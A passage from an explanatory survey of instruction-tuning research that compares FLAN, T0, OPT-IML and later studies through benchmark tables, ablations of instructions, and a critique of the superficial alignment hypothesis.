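| WSC (coreference) | 50 | 57.7 | 64.4 | +6.7 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 33 | 32.9 | 39.4 | +6.5 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 27.7 | 33.7 | +5.9 |

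The average rose from 43.2 to 62.5, but four datasets account for most of the increase. On the other seven, T0 gained between 6 and 12 points. T0's base model scored close to chance on almost every dataset, even Story Cloze and COPA, where FLAN's base model scored 79.5 and 90.0 without examples on prompts written for GPT-3. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that T0's largest gains come partly from getting the model to respond to the prompt at all.

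T0's gains were smaller on the 14 BIG-bench tasks, which are further from its training data. It beat its base model on all of them, by 10.6 points on average, but on half of them the gain was four points or less. Scores rose from 31.0 to 55.4 on logical deduction, for example, but only from 51.6 to 52.5 on telling true statements from common misconceptions.

### FLAN by type of task

Wei and colleagues tested more kinds of task, and tested both models with and without examples. The averages below come from their scores for individual datasets. Translation is scored in BLEU and text from facts in ROUGE-1, so the rows are not comparable.

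| Task cluster | Base model, no examples | Base model, with examples | FLAN, no examples | FLAN, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (nine datasets) | 44.1 | 47.7 | 54.1 | 59.0 |
| Reading comprehension (BoolQ, OpenBookQA, SQuAD 2) | 44.6 | 55.2 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| Questions answered from memory (two ARC sets, TriviaQA) | 45.6 | 61.8 | 65.4 | 67.1 |
| Sentiment (four datasets) | 63.5 | 82.1 | 88.6 | 89.0 |
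| Translation (six directions) | 10.0 | 31.7 | 31.0 | 33.0 |
| Text from facts (four datasets) | 8.8 | 59.4 | 48.9 | 60.5 |

Without examples in the prompt, instruction tuning raised scores by about 10 points on natural language inference and 40 on writing text from facts. When both models had examples, it raised scores by about 11 points on inference and 12 on reading comprehension, but only about one point each on translation and writing text from facts. FLAN, the tuned model, had a small advantage in this second comparison because it was given up to 16 examples, while the base model was given at most ten.

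A likely reason is that the tasks are difficult in different ways. In translation, the base model mainly needs an indication of what output the user wants, which a few examples provide. In natural language inference, examples raised the base model's score by less than four points, so tuning must have added something a handful of examples could not.

In the same study, Wei and colleagues also tested whether a better prompt could have closed the gap. They used prompt tuning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and uses training data to learn a few vectors, here ten, that go in front of every input. They tuned prompts for both models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, and again kept each task's cluster out of FLAN's instruction tuning. With 32 training examples per task, the base model averaged 63.8 and FLAN 78.1. With the full training sets, the averages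 were 79.2 and 87.4. Because the prompt was optimised for each model, an unlucky choice of wording can't explain the remaining eight points.

### OPT-IML at two sizes

Iyer and colleagues tuned the 30- and 175-billion-parameter versions of OPT, a family of open models from Meta. They compared each tuned model with its base model on test tasks from four collections and on 14 tasks that OPT's developers had used. One collection, UnifiedSKG, covers databases and other structured data. Its held-out tasks include DART, which turns facts into text.

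| Test | OPT 30B | OPT-IML 30B | OPT 175B | OPT-IML 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN, no examples | 39.2 | 60.9 | 40.6 | 65.7 |
| FLAN, five examples | 43.1 | 58.3 | 45.8 | 65.6 |
| PromptSource, no examples | 44.9 | 48.3 | 46.5 | 53.2 |
| PromptSource, five examples | 45.9 | 50.1 | 48.8 | 55.6 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions, no examples | 32.3 | 47.9 | 33.3 | 51.5 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions, five examples | 44.8 | 46.9 | 45.2 | 53.0 |
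| DART, no examples | 14.4 | 43.0 | 22.5 | 44.1 |
| DART, five examples | 40.6 | 44.3 | 48.7 | 49.8 |
| OPT's own 14 tasks, no examples | 59.2 | 66.3 | 61.4 | 68.2 |
| OPT's own 14 tasks, 32 examples | 60.5 | 64.4 | 69.9 | 70.3 |

Without examples in the prompt, the tuned 30-billion-parameter model beat the untuned 175-billion-parameter one in every comparison. With examples, the tuned model scored lower on DART and on OPT's own tasks. Tuning is therefore a substitute for a larger model mainly when users give no examples.

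The FLAN tests show the largest average gain, 25 points at 175 billion parameters, but only 11 of their 15 datasets come from categories that Iyer and colleagues held out completely. The gain on those 11 was 23.5 points. It was 29.8 points on the other four, which are question-answering and reading datasets from categories the model had trained on. Most of the gain therefore remained when the whole category was held out.

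The PromptSource average understates the gain because of one dataset, CrowS-Pairs, in which the model judges whether a sentence illustrates a stereotype. Tuning lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's score on this dataset from 85.5 to 34.4. Both untuned models scored exactly 85.5, which suggests that they gave the same answer nearly every time. Without CrowS-Pairs, the larger model's average zero-shot gain is 11.9 points instead of 6.7.

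Prompts make an even larger difference. Several datasets appear in more than one set of tests, so the same two models answered the same questions with different prompts. OPT's developers used a single prompt per task, adapted from those OpenAI had refined for GPT-3. The PromptSource and FLAN figures are averages over many prompts, some poor. All scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models with no examples in the prompt.

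| Dataset | Prompts | OPT | OPT-IML | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze | OPT's own | 82.9 | 83.3 | +0.4 |
| Story Cloze | PromptSource | 57.0 | 95.0 | +38.0 |
| ARC, easy questions | OPT's own | 67.0 | 70.8 | +3.8 |
| ARC, easy questions | FLAN | 39.4 | 80.5 | +41.1 |
| Winogrande | OPT's own | 73.7 | 73.0 | −0.7 |
| Winogrande | FLAN | 57.7 | 62.4 | +4.7 |
| RTE | OPT's own | 60.3 | 84.8 | +24.5 |
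| RTE | FLAN | 53.8 | 80.9 | +27.1 |

Depending on the prompts, the gain on Story Cloze is either negligible or 38 points. Iyer and colleagues conclude that an advantage of tuning on such tasks may be that users no longer need to engineer their prompts. Comparing each model on the prompts that suit it best gives a fairer estimate of the change in ability. By that measure, tuning gained 12 points on Story Cloze, 13.5 on ARC, 24.5 on RTE and nothing on Winogrande. Of these four gains, the one on RTE depends least on the prompts. FLAN's average gain on inference tasks was similarly steady, at about 10 points without examples and 11 with them.

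Tuning can also make a model worse at using examples in its prompt. MultiWoZ tests whether a model can keep track of what a customer has asked for during a conversation. With five examples, the score fell from 87.6 for OPT to 40.0 for the tuned version, OPT-IML, at 30 billion parameters, and from 79.9 to 59.0 at 175 billion. This may be because OPT-IML was trained almost entirely on prompts without examples, though Iyer and colleagues do not test this.

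In one study, results got worse when examples were added to the training prompts. In a version where about 7% of the training prompts contained examples, the average score on test prompts with five examples fell from 56.0 to 51.6. The model had apparently overfitted to the three line breaks that separated the examples, since changing the separator at test time largely fixed the problem. Longpre and colleagues varied their separators and found that training prompts with examples helped.

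### Variety of tasks against quantity of data

Wei and colleagues held out three task clusters (inference, closed-book question answering and commonsense reasoning) and tuned FLAN on one to seven of the others, adding those with the most datasets first. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven. Because the clusters were added in a fixed order, the experiment can't show which cluster helps with which test. In a separate comparison using all seven clusters, increasing the number of datasets in each from one to four also improved the average, by almost 10%.

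Wang and colleagues extended the range to 757 tasks, drawn at random from their training set. The score on unseen tasks grew log-linearly, which means that each doubling of the number of tasks N adds about the same amount b:

score ≈ a + b · log₂ N.

The 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 after training on 128 tasks and 54.3 after training on all 757, a gain of about 2.3 points each time the number of tasks doubled. This log-linear growth has no ceiling in this range, but if the trend continued, another ten points would take about 20 times as many tasks.

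Adding tasks also adds training examples, so this curve alone does not show that variety causes the gain. But the earlier finding was that more examples per task stopped helping at 64, which is only about 48,000 examples across all 757 tasks, so the gain comes from variety.

Iyer and colleagues found a similar pattern with a much larger model, OPT 30B, which they tuned on 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tasks, with each set contained in the next. With more tasks, scores rose on held-out categories and on new tasks from trained categories, but not on the tasks the model had trained on in every run.

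It is less clear why variety helps. The model may learn a general skill of reading and answering requests. Or each additional task may only raise the chance that something in the training set closely resembles the test. Both explanations fit a log-linear curve. The finding by He and colleagues that test loss falls fastest on similar examples favours the second, at least where researchers split tasks at random.

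More variety does not always help. When Iyer and colleagues increased the number of task categories from 4 to 93, zero-shot scores improved but five-example scores tended to fall. The first four categories already contained 673 tasks, so the baseline was strong. Adding just 0.5% of chat dialogue to the training mix lowered the zero-shot average from 46.0 to 44.8, because the model became worse at answering in the required format.

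T0's gains from additional training datasets were less consistent than its developers describe. They expanded the training set from 39 datasets to 49 and then 55, and report that the median rose on all five inference datasets each time. But their full results show that the first expansion lowered the median on three of the five, including a drop from 81.2 to 65.0 on RTE. With 55 datasets, all five medians were above those of the original T0. Adding the wrong datasets can evidently reduce performance, even when the overall trend is upward.

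### Prompts per dataset

T0's developers trained versions of it with different numbers of prompts per dataset, keeping the number of training steps the same. The averages here are taken across the medians for all 11 held-out datasets.

| Prompts per dataset | Average of the medians | CB | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 33.9 | 51.8 |
| 1 | 57.3 | 50.9 | 79.2 |
| 5.7 on average | 60.0 | 64.3 | 74.9 |
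| 8.03 on average | 62.5 | 78.6 | 81.2 |

Using one prompt per dataset accounted for 14 of the 19 points gained. Adding more prompts helped less, and most of the gain from the last increase in prompts came from CB and RTE. CB has so few examples that its scores are unreliable. The last increase also added the reversed tasks, not just new wordings, so it is partly another test of task variety.

Training with a single prompt per dataset did not consistently make the model less sensitive to wording. Increasing this to an average of 5.7 prompts narrowed the spread in scores between test prompts on seven of the 11 datasets, and adding the reversed tasks narrowed it on eight.

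For FLAN, Wei and colleagues compared one, four and ten templates per dataset and found almost no difference, and none once each cluster had four datasets. They had written ten templates to prevent overfitting to any one of them, and suggest that a model of this size may not overfit so easily. T0's developers suggest instead that the results differ because their own prompts were more varied. One of their prompts presents paraphrase detection as the problem of a website administrator who wants to merge duplicate questions. Neither group tested its explanation. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because in both the first prompt produced most of the gain and adding tasks helped more than adding wordings.

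### Model size

The two 2021 studies differed more sharply on small models. Wei and colleagues tuned versions of their base model with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Tuning substantially improved the two largest on held-out tasks but made the three smallest worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the small models' capacity and left little for new tasks.

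T0's developers, by contrast, report gains with only 3 billion parameters. At that size, T0 scored 85.1 on Story Cloze, 74.9 on COPA and 64.1 on RTE, all well above guessing. But it was within three points of guessing on Winogrande, WiC, HellaSwag and all three rounds of ANLI, so the gains were concentrated in the other five of the 11 datasets. The developers offer two explanations for the disagreement with FLAN. The first is that T0's base model, T5, is an encoder-decoder model, in which one part reads the input and another writes the output, and it was pretrained to fill in missing passages, whereas FLAN's base model only predicts the next token. The second is that T0's prompts were more diverse.

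Later results count against the capacity explanation, at least in its simple form. Wang and colleagues tuned T5 models of five sizes on 757 tasks, and scores on unseen tasks rose steadily with size. Even T5-large, with about 770 million parameters, scored 48.0, nearly 18 points above the untuned 11-billion-parameter model, so hundreds of tasks clearly did not exhaust T5-large's capacity. It also nearly matched the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 tasks, so more tasks can compensate for a smaller model.

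These are all T5 models, so we can't learn from them whether architecture matters. A comparison by Iyer and colleagues is more useful for that, because it covers T5 as well as OPT and PaLM, which predict the next token as FLAN's base model does. The tuned versions of T5 and PaLM come from Google's later Flan work. MMLU scores are with five examples in the prompt and BIG-Bench Hard scores with three.

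| Base model | MMLU before | MMLU after | BIG-Bench Hard before | BIG-Bench Hard after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 25.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 | 26.5 |
| T5 11B | 25.9 | 54.9 | 29.5 | 45.3 |
| OPT 30B | 26.1 | 43.2 | 28.4 | 30.9 |
| PaLM 62B | 55.1 | 59.6 | 37.4 | 47.5 |
| OPT 175B | 34.2 | 47.1 | 30.2 | 35.7 |
| PaLM 540B | 71.3 | 73.5 | 49.1 | 57.9 |

The smallest OPT model gained a little on MMLU and lost a little on BIG-Bench Hard. Without examples in the prompt, its MMLU score rose more, from 23.5 to 34.9, so a small next-token model can benefit from tuning. However, MMLU is an easier test of transfer than FLAN's held-out clusters, because the training data contained plenty of other question answering. T5's far larger gains support the view that architecture or pretraining matters, but T5 was also pretrained on over five times as much text as OPT. In this table, model size alone predicts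 the gain poorly. On MMLU, tuning added least to the best base model, which could already answer most of the questions.

The choice of baseline may explain part of the original disagreement. T0's base model was given the same instructions as T0 and scored close to chance on nearly every dataset, so tuning could hardly make it worse. FLAN's base model was given prompts written for GPT-3, which are closer to ordinary text. Such prompts can raise an untuned model's score by 25 points or more, as the OPT results show. Tuning could easily have improved a small FLAN model's score with instructions and still left it below that stronger baseline. To test this explanation, researchers would have to tune small models of both architectures on the same collection and test the base models on both kinds of prompt.

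### Tasks that are already text continuation

Some tasks need no instruction. For example, a model can choose the right ending for a story by continuing the story, as it learned to do in pretraining. Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on seven commonsense and coreference tasks of this kind, and it beat its base model on only three. They conclude that instruction tuning is not useful when instructions are largely redundant.

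The losses were small, however. FLAN scored 56.4 on HellaSwag against 57.0 for the base model, and 67.3 on Winogrande against 68.3. With OPT's own prompts, tuning the 175-billion-parameter model also made little difference, changing the zero-shot scores on Story Cloze, Winogrande and two similar datasets by less than one point. But FLAN gained 12.7 points on Story Cloze, so the rule has exceptions.

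Instructions can lower a tuned model's score. T0 scored 33.7 on HellaSwag with instructions and 57.9 without them, which is about the same as FLAN's score. Removing the instructions made little difference on Winogrande. T0's developers do not report the base model's HellaSwag score without instructions, so it is unclear whether the 57.9 reflects any gain from tuning. A developer who sees a tuned model fail on a task like this should try it without instructions before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

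The rule also assumes that the base model is good at continuing text. The LAMBADA task is to predict the last word of a passage, which is very close to pretraining on next-word prediction. On the version of the dataset used for GPT-3, T0 scored 40.5 and its T5 base model only 10.7. Most of T5's pretraining consisted of filling gaps in text instead of continuing it, so the model had more to learn from tuning, even on this task.

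### Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning

Narrow evidence from instruction following suggests that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised tuning. A plausible reason is that it does not tie the model to particular wordings.

Ren and colleagues compared the two on models that had already been post-trained. Their training set starts from 3,000 instructions, to which GPT-4o added constraints. They split each instruction into versions with one constraint, two constraints and so on up to five, so that the model could earn rewards early in training. The reward for an answer is the average of its scores on the individual constraints. For constraints that a program can't check, such as writing in a certain style, they trained a reward model without human labels. They used pairs of answers from before and after the constraint was added, and labelled the later answer as meeting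 it.

| Distill-Qwen-7B | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.7 | 36.0 | 41.7 |
| After supervised tuning | 62.7 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 |

Supervised tuning had almost no effect on this model or the other Qwen model in the same study. But the researchers were testing their own reinforcement learning method, and all three benchmarks have constraints similar to those in the training data. The comparison therefore shows which method taught these constraints better, but provides little evidence about performance on unseen tasks.

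They also tested the reinforcement-learned model, but not the supervised one, on benchmarks with different constraints. Its score rose from 55.2 to 60.7 on ComplexBench and from 13.9 to 16.3 on MultiChallenge, but fell from 47.2 to 46.9 on AgentIF. Some of the improvement transferred, but the gains were smaller than on IFEval. A proper comparison would train one base model with both methods on the same prompts, and would hold out whole task clusters as FLAN did.

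### Failures on changed instructions

A tuned model can do very well on its task but fail when the instruction changes. In *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested six models that classify items in a network, such as research papers linked by citations. These models compress a paper and its neighbours into a few vectors, which go into the prompt alongside a written instruction. Developers usually train and test them with one fixed instruction per task.

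Zhang and colleagues kept the network data the same but reworded the instruction, replaced the list of categories with a new one, or asked for the least probable category instead of the most probable. For the last test, they counted how often a model no longer gave the original category for papers it had classified correctly. The table shows averages over datasets for four of the models.

| Model | Original instruction | Reworded | New categories | Least probable category |
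|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA | 84.3 | 81.5 | 13.5 | 2.7 |
| GOFA | 70.0 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 3.0 |
| GraphGPT | 54.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 47.6 |
| TEA-GLM | 47.5 | 35.7 | 35.3 | 55.5 |

When asked for the least probable category, LLaGA still gave the original one 97% of the time. It did well on reworded instructions, so a test that only paraphrased the instruction would have missed the problem. GOFA handled new categories but also failed to reverse the task. The two less accurate models look more flexible, but the last column overstates their flexibility because it counts any output other than the original category as a success, including nonsense.

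These are specialised models trained on few tasks, so the result does not apply directly to FLAN or T0. It shows what can happen without the variety of tasks and prompts in their training data. Zhang and colleagues found that additional instruction tuning improved performance on the original instructions and on the new ones it covered, but did not fully solve the problem.

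## How to tell whether the model follows the instruction

A tuned model can improve on an unseen task without getting better at following instructions. It may only have learned what an answer looks like, as in the film-review example, or tuning may have made an ability from pretraining easier to bring out. Alternatively, the model may be working out the task from the instruction. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model, and the score alone doesn't show which ones are. Researchers have therefore removed, replaced, damaged or reversed the instruction and measured how the score changes.

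### Removing the instruction

Wei and colleagues tuned two more versions of FLAN's base model without instructions. They trained one on only inputs and answers, such as "The dog runs." with the target "Le chien court." For the other, they put the task and dataset names before each input, as in "[Translation: WMT'14 to French] The dog runs." They tested both on held-out clusters, with no examples in the prompt. The last row averages their main results for the untuned base model on the same datasets.

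| Tuned on | Tested with | Inference | Reading comprehension | Questions answered from memory | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Bare inputs | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Tags | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Tags | Tags | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
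| Nothing (base model) | Prompts written for GPT-3 | 47.0 | 60.9 | 35.9 | 10.0 | 38.5 |

Training on many tasks without instructions did not improve the average score. The comparison is a little unfair, because the base model was tested with prompts that suited it, while the model tuned on bare inputs was given instructions for the first time in the test. The model that had tags in both training and testing had no such mismatch, and it still averaged eight points less than FLAN.

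The exception is natural language inference, where the model with tags beat FLAN. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the very small CB dataset, on which the model with tags scored 83.9 and FLAN 64.1. But without CB, both models average about 54 on the other four inference datasets, so the tags still did as well as full instructions. Inference is also where tuning did best relative to few-shot prompting. That gain evidently doesn't depend on instructions written as sentences, although a tag that names the task is a kind of short instruction.

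### Swapping one kind of instruction for another

Wang and colleagues also tested unfamiliar prompt formats with one example per prompt, and these results show more about what the model uses. Scores are ROUGE-L on unseen tasks.

| Trained on | Tested with the task's name | Tested with a definition | Tested with one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's name | 21.2 | 33.3 | 16.8 |
| A definition | 17.3 | 45.0 | 31.1 |
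| One example | 10.9 | 22.1 | 43.9 |
| A definition and one example | 11.1 | 42.2 | 43.8 |

The model trained on definitions scored 45.0 when prompted with a definition but only 31.1 when prompted with one example. A model trained on examples scored 43.9 with one example. Copying the output of a random example scores 28.5 on these tasks, so the definition-trained model gained very little from the example. If tuning taught a general skill of working out what the user wants, that skill should have carried over better to prompts with an example. The model seems instead to have learned to use the part of the prompt that was useful in training.

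The model trained only on task names scored 12 points higher when the test prompt contained a definition, so it had some ability to use definitions without being trained on them. Training on examples alone seems to have weakened this ability, since the model trained that way scored just 22.1 with definitions.

The definition-trained model scored 28 points lower when it had only a task name, so its performance depends on the definition, but this result doesn't show which part of the definition helps. Besides explaining the task, the definition of a classification task lists the permitted labels, and a model could gain a lot from that list alone.

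### Keeping only the labels

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) shortened the task definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions. For classification tasks they kept only the list of labels, and for tasks with free-text answers they deleted the definition. They tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on the shortened prompts and tested it on prompts shortened in the same way. It did almost as well as a model tuned and tested on full definitions.

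Kung and Peng also gave the model misleading examples, whose answers were of the right kind but wrong for the input. With up to 50 training items per task, a model trained on these did almost as well as one trained on correct examples. With 200 items, correct examples had a slight advantage. They suggest that the gains from instruction tuning may come from "superficial patterns" such as the output format.

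The experiment is weaker than it looks, because the prompts contained the same information twice. When Kung and Peng shortened the definitions, each prompt still had two correct examples from which the model could infer the task. When they made the example misleading, the prompt still included the full definition. The results show that a model can learn to do without one source of information if it has another, but not that a model trained on full definitions ignores them.

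Changing the prompt only at test time is a better way to tell whether a model follows the instruction, and Kung and Peng did this too. Misleading examples in the test prompt lowered the scores of all their models, including the one trained on misleading examples. They also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on model-written instructions, without training it on these tasks. Shortening the definitions lowered its score by 3.4 points on classification tasks and by 9.6 points on free-text tasks, from 44.4 to 34.8. Alpaca therefore did use the definitions, mostly on tasks where a list of labels could not replace them.

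Their most useful result is a baseline that picks one of the permitted labels at random.

| Classification tasks | Answers that are permitted labels | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned T5 | 27% | 12.8 |
| Tuned on one item per task | 97% | 43 |
| Tuned on 200 items per task | – | 52 |
| Random permitted label | 100% | 42.6 |

Tuning on 200 items per task raised exact match by 39 points, but random guessing among the labels would have achieved 30 of those points. Most of the measured gain could therefore come from learning to answer with a label. When the untuned model answered with a permitted label, it was correct about 47% of the time, compared with 44% after tuning on one item per task. This comparison is rough because the two percentages cover different sets of questions, but it gives no sign that so little tuning made the model better at choosing the correct label.

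Constrained decoding, which forces the model to choose among the permitted labels, removes this effect. It raised T0's exact match on classification from 34.0 to 51.3, while the small T5 model, tuned on ten items per task, rose only from 44.3 to 47.1 and fell behind T0. T0's overall ROUGE-L on the benchmark rose from 32.3 to 40.7. So a good part of the reason for T0's low scores on Wang and colleagues' tasks, which the section on scoring left unexplained, was that its answers were in the wrong form.

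Learning the format can't explain every gain, however. T0 was evaluated with rank classification, which limits both the base model and the tuned model to the listed answers, and tuning still raised the RTE score by 29 points.

### Damaging the wording

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, damaged instructions in six ways: deleting stop words such as "the" and "of", deleting other words, shuffling words, replacing words, inserting words, or adding spelling mistakes. Each method except stop-word deletion affected about a quarter of the words in an instruction. They tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on 122,806 examples from three instruction datasets, varying the share of damaged instructions from none to all.

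Damaging the training instructions did not lower scores and sometimes raised them slightly. Llama 70B scored 78.1 on MMLU after tuning on clean instructions and 78.6 after tuning on damaged ones. When the researchers damaged all the test instructions, the scores fell to 71.4 and 72.8 respectively. On BIG-Bench Hard, damaging the test instructions lowered both models' scores by about 11 points, so the models clearly used the wording to some extent. The untuned base model also lost seven points on MMLU and ten on BIG-Bench Hard, which suggests that much of the reliance on wording comes from pretraining.

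(Their GSM8K results with damaged test instructions are best ignored. The untuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 79.9 with clean instructions, 12.5 with a quarter of them damaged and 42.7 with all of them damaged. Scores should not rise as more instructions are damaged, so there was probably an error in the scoring.)

A more extreme test used Llama 8B, tuned on a version of Alpaca with GPT-4's answers and with all the words in every instruction shuffled. The test instructions were unaltered. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and its score is the share of replies that are both true and informative.

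| Llama 3.1 8B | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 65.8 | 55.8 | 33.5 |
| Tuned on original instructions | 60.9 | 56.0 | 60.2 |
| Tuned on fully shuffled instructions | 62.3 | 58.0 | 61.3 |

Alajrami and colleagues conclude that models may not need to understand an instruction completely to learn from it. The first two columns are weak evidence for this, because tuning on intact instructions didn't improve those scores either. TruthfulQA is better evidence. Its score rose by 27 points, and shuffling the instructions didn't reduce that gain, so the gain must come mostly from the answers in the training data. But a shuffled instruction still contains every word of the original, and the task is easy to guess from "paragraph the summarize following".

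Which words remain in an instruction seems to matter more than their order. In a few examples from BIG-Bench Hard, a Llama 70B model tuned on damaged instructions had to choose the phrase with correctly ordered adjectives. It answered correctly when the question lacked stop words or contained misspellings, but wrongly when "correct" was replaced by "following" or when "sentence" and "order" were missing. Each question had two options, so these few answers can illustrate the point but not prove it.

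### Training answers that fit several instructions

A model can learn to ignore instructions if it doesn't need them to predict the answers. With a short news story as input, the same sentence might be a good response to "Answer the question" and to "Summarise the passage". Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, measure how common this is with a score for each training example. For input X, answer Y and instruction I, a language model first writes K other instructions I₁, …, I_K that a user might plausibly give for the same input, without seeing the answer. The score is

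TSS = log p(Y | I, X) − log [(1/K) Σₖ p(Y | Iₖ, X)].

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.06 under the real instruction. If its average probability under the alternative instructions is 0.05, the score is log 1.2, or 0.18, and the model learns almost nothing about the instruction from the example. If the average is 0.0006, the score is log 100, or 4.6.

Kadasi and colleagues tuned three models of about a billion parameters or less on the highest-scoring examples, and reported better results than with randomly selected examples when the training budget was small. They tested the models on general benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag, so the results don't show that the models followed instructions more closely. The score also depends on the model that computes it. A small base model that is barely affected by instructions will give nearly every example a low score, even when the instruction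 fully determines the answer.

### Asking for something other than the usual answer

A model asked for the wrong answer to a familiar question can't succeed just by knowing the task or its format. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) told models to choose an incorrect multiple-choice option, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They tested five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on three datasets per task, with three wordings of each instruction.

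They report a failure rate. If y is the correct answer, ŷₛ the model's answer to the ordinary instruction and ŷₙ its answer to the unusual one, the rate is

P(ŷₙ = y | ŷₛ = y).

This counts only the questions that the model can answer, so it doesn't punish a weak model for lack of knowledge.

| Multiple-choice dataset | Failure rate, 0.8B | Failure rate, 27B |
|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle (reading comprehension) | 95.7% | 4.2% |
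| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 79.8% | 0.5% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 70.6% | 1.4% |

When the instruction ruled out the correct answer, the smallest model still chose it more often than the 25% expected from picking at random among four options. Similarly, all five models classified sentiment well when asked normally, but the small ones often gave the true sentiment when asked for the opposite. The wording of the instruction mattered most for the models with 4 and 9 billion parameters.

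The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. Failure rates mostly fell as model size increased, but on MultiArith, a set of only 180 problems, the 27-billion-parameter model failed more often than the 9-billion-parameter one. The measure is also too lenient for arithmetic, because it counts any number except the original answer as a success, even when the model tried to double that answer and got it wrong.

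This test gives the clearest evidence that a model can follow an instruction and not just perform a task. When told to avoid the correct answer, the largest model almost always did so, even though it could have given that answer. The specialised graph model LLaGA, described in the previous section, failed a similar test 97% of the time, so training on instructions does not guarantee this ability. But every Qwen model had been through its developers' full post-training, and Farajidizaji and Raina did not test the base models, so their results can't show how much of the improvement came from supervised instruction tuning, from later training, or from the greater ability of a larger base model.

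### The claim that tuning teaches only style and format

In 2023 LIMA's developers called their view the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model learns almost everything in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use with users. Its supporters rely on four observations:

- **A little data is enough.** LIMA became a strong chat model with 1,000 examples, a tiny amount next to its pretraining data.
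- **Small changes to the model are enough.** LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the rest of the model alone, adapts it by training less than 1% as many parameters as the model has.
- **A prompt can be enough.** In 2024 Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt, URIAL, that made base models follow instructions without any training.
- **Tuning mostly changes words of style.** Lin and colleagues also compared models' next-token probabilities before and after tuning. Most of the changes affected stylistic tokens, such as transitional words, while the factual content came from the untuned model.

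None of this establishes the hypothesis. A method that uses few resources may work well, but one that uses more may still teach the model more. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, make this objection and give an example that shows the problem with counting tokens. A customer buys pastries for $204, $160 and $330. A base model that had acquired only the style of a tuned one set up the sum correctly but gave the total as $894. The fully tuned model gave the correct total, $694. The base and tuned models disagreed mostly on tokens that affected style, such as opening with "To" instead of a heading, but they also disagreed on the digit that made the answer correct.

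Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gain is superficial, in the sense that changing only the model's last step can reproduce it. A language model first turns the text so far into a vector h, then multiplies h by a matrix W to get a score for each possible next token. The researchers kept everything that produces h fixed in the Llama 2 base models and trained only a change to W, to bring the output probabilities as close as possible to those of Llama 2 Chat. The new matrix can make some words more likely than others, but it can't change how the model processes the text.

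| Llama 2 version | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7 | 6.6 | 34 | 23 |
| With the URIAL prompt | 4.9 | 17.7 | 41 | 50 |
| Tuned on LIMA's data | 5.8 | 11.4 | 42 | 51 |
| With a new output matrix | 14.0 | 22.6 | 66 | 55 |
| Chat model | 23.0 | 32.4 | 68 | 71 |

On average, the new matrix recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. Chen and colleagues conclude that much, but not all, of the gain is superficial. Their result also shows that style and ability are hard to separate. The new matrix made the model write out its working step by step, a change of style that led it to get more sums right.

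Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". When they tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples, performance kept improving, following a power law in which each doubling of the data has the same proportional effect. According to *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), which builds on their work, style and formatting stopped improving after as few as 100 examples while reasoning continued to improve. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that post-training can make a model much better at using new knowledge to answer questions that take several steps.

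Part of this dispute comes from the vagueness of words like "knowledge" and "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a pretrained model with parameters θ, they define

C(T at δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it has access to θ.

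The program may contain a prompt, training examples or new parameters, so the measure puts LIMA, LoRA and URIAL on the same scale. The hypothesis is then that short programs give high scores on many tasks that would otherwise need long ones. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any working program gives an upper limit. The researchers keep programs short by using the model itself to compress the text inside them, so text to which the model assigns high probability takes up little space.

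Without help, all the pretrained models tested scored below 30% on GSM8K. A program of only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%, and one of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter version's English–French BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4. A few hundred bytes can't teach a model arithmetic or French, so those abilities must already have been in the base model. Earlier instruction tuning is unlikely to explain them, because the Olmo 3 checkpoint came from the end of the first training stage, before its developers added most of the instruction data.

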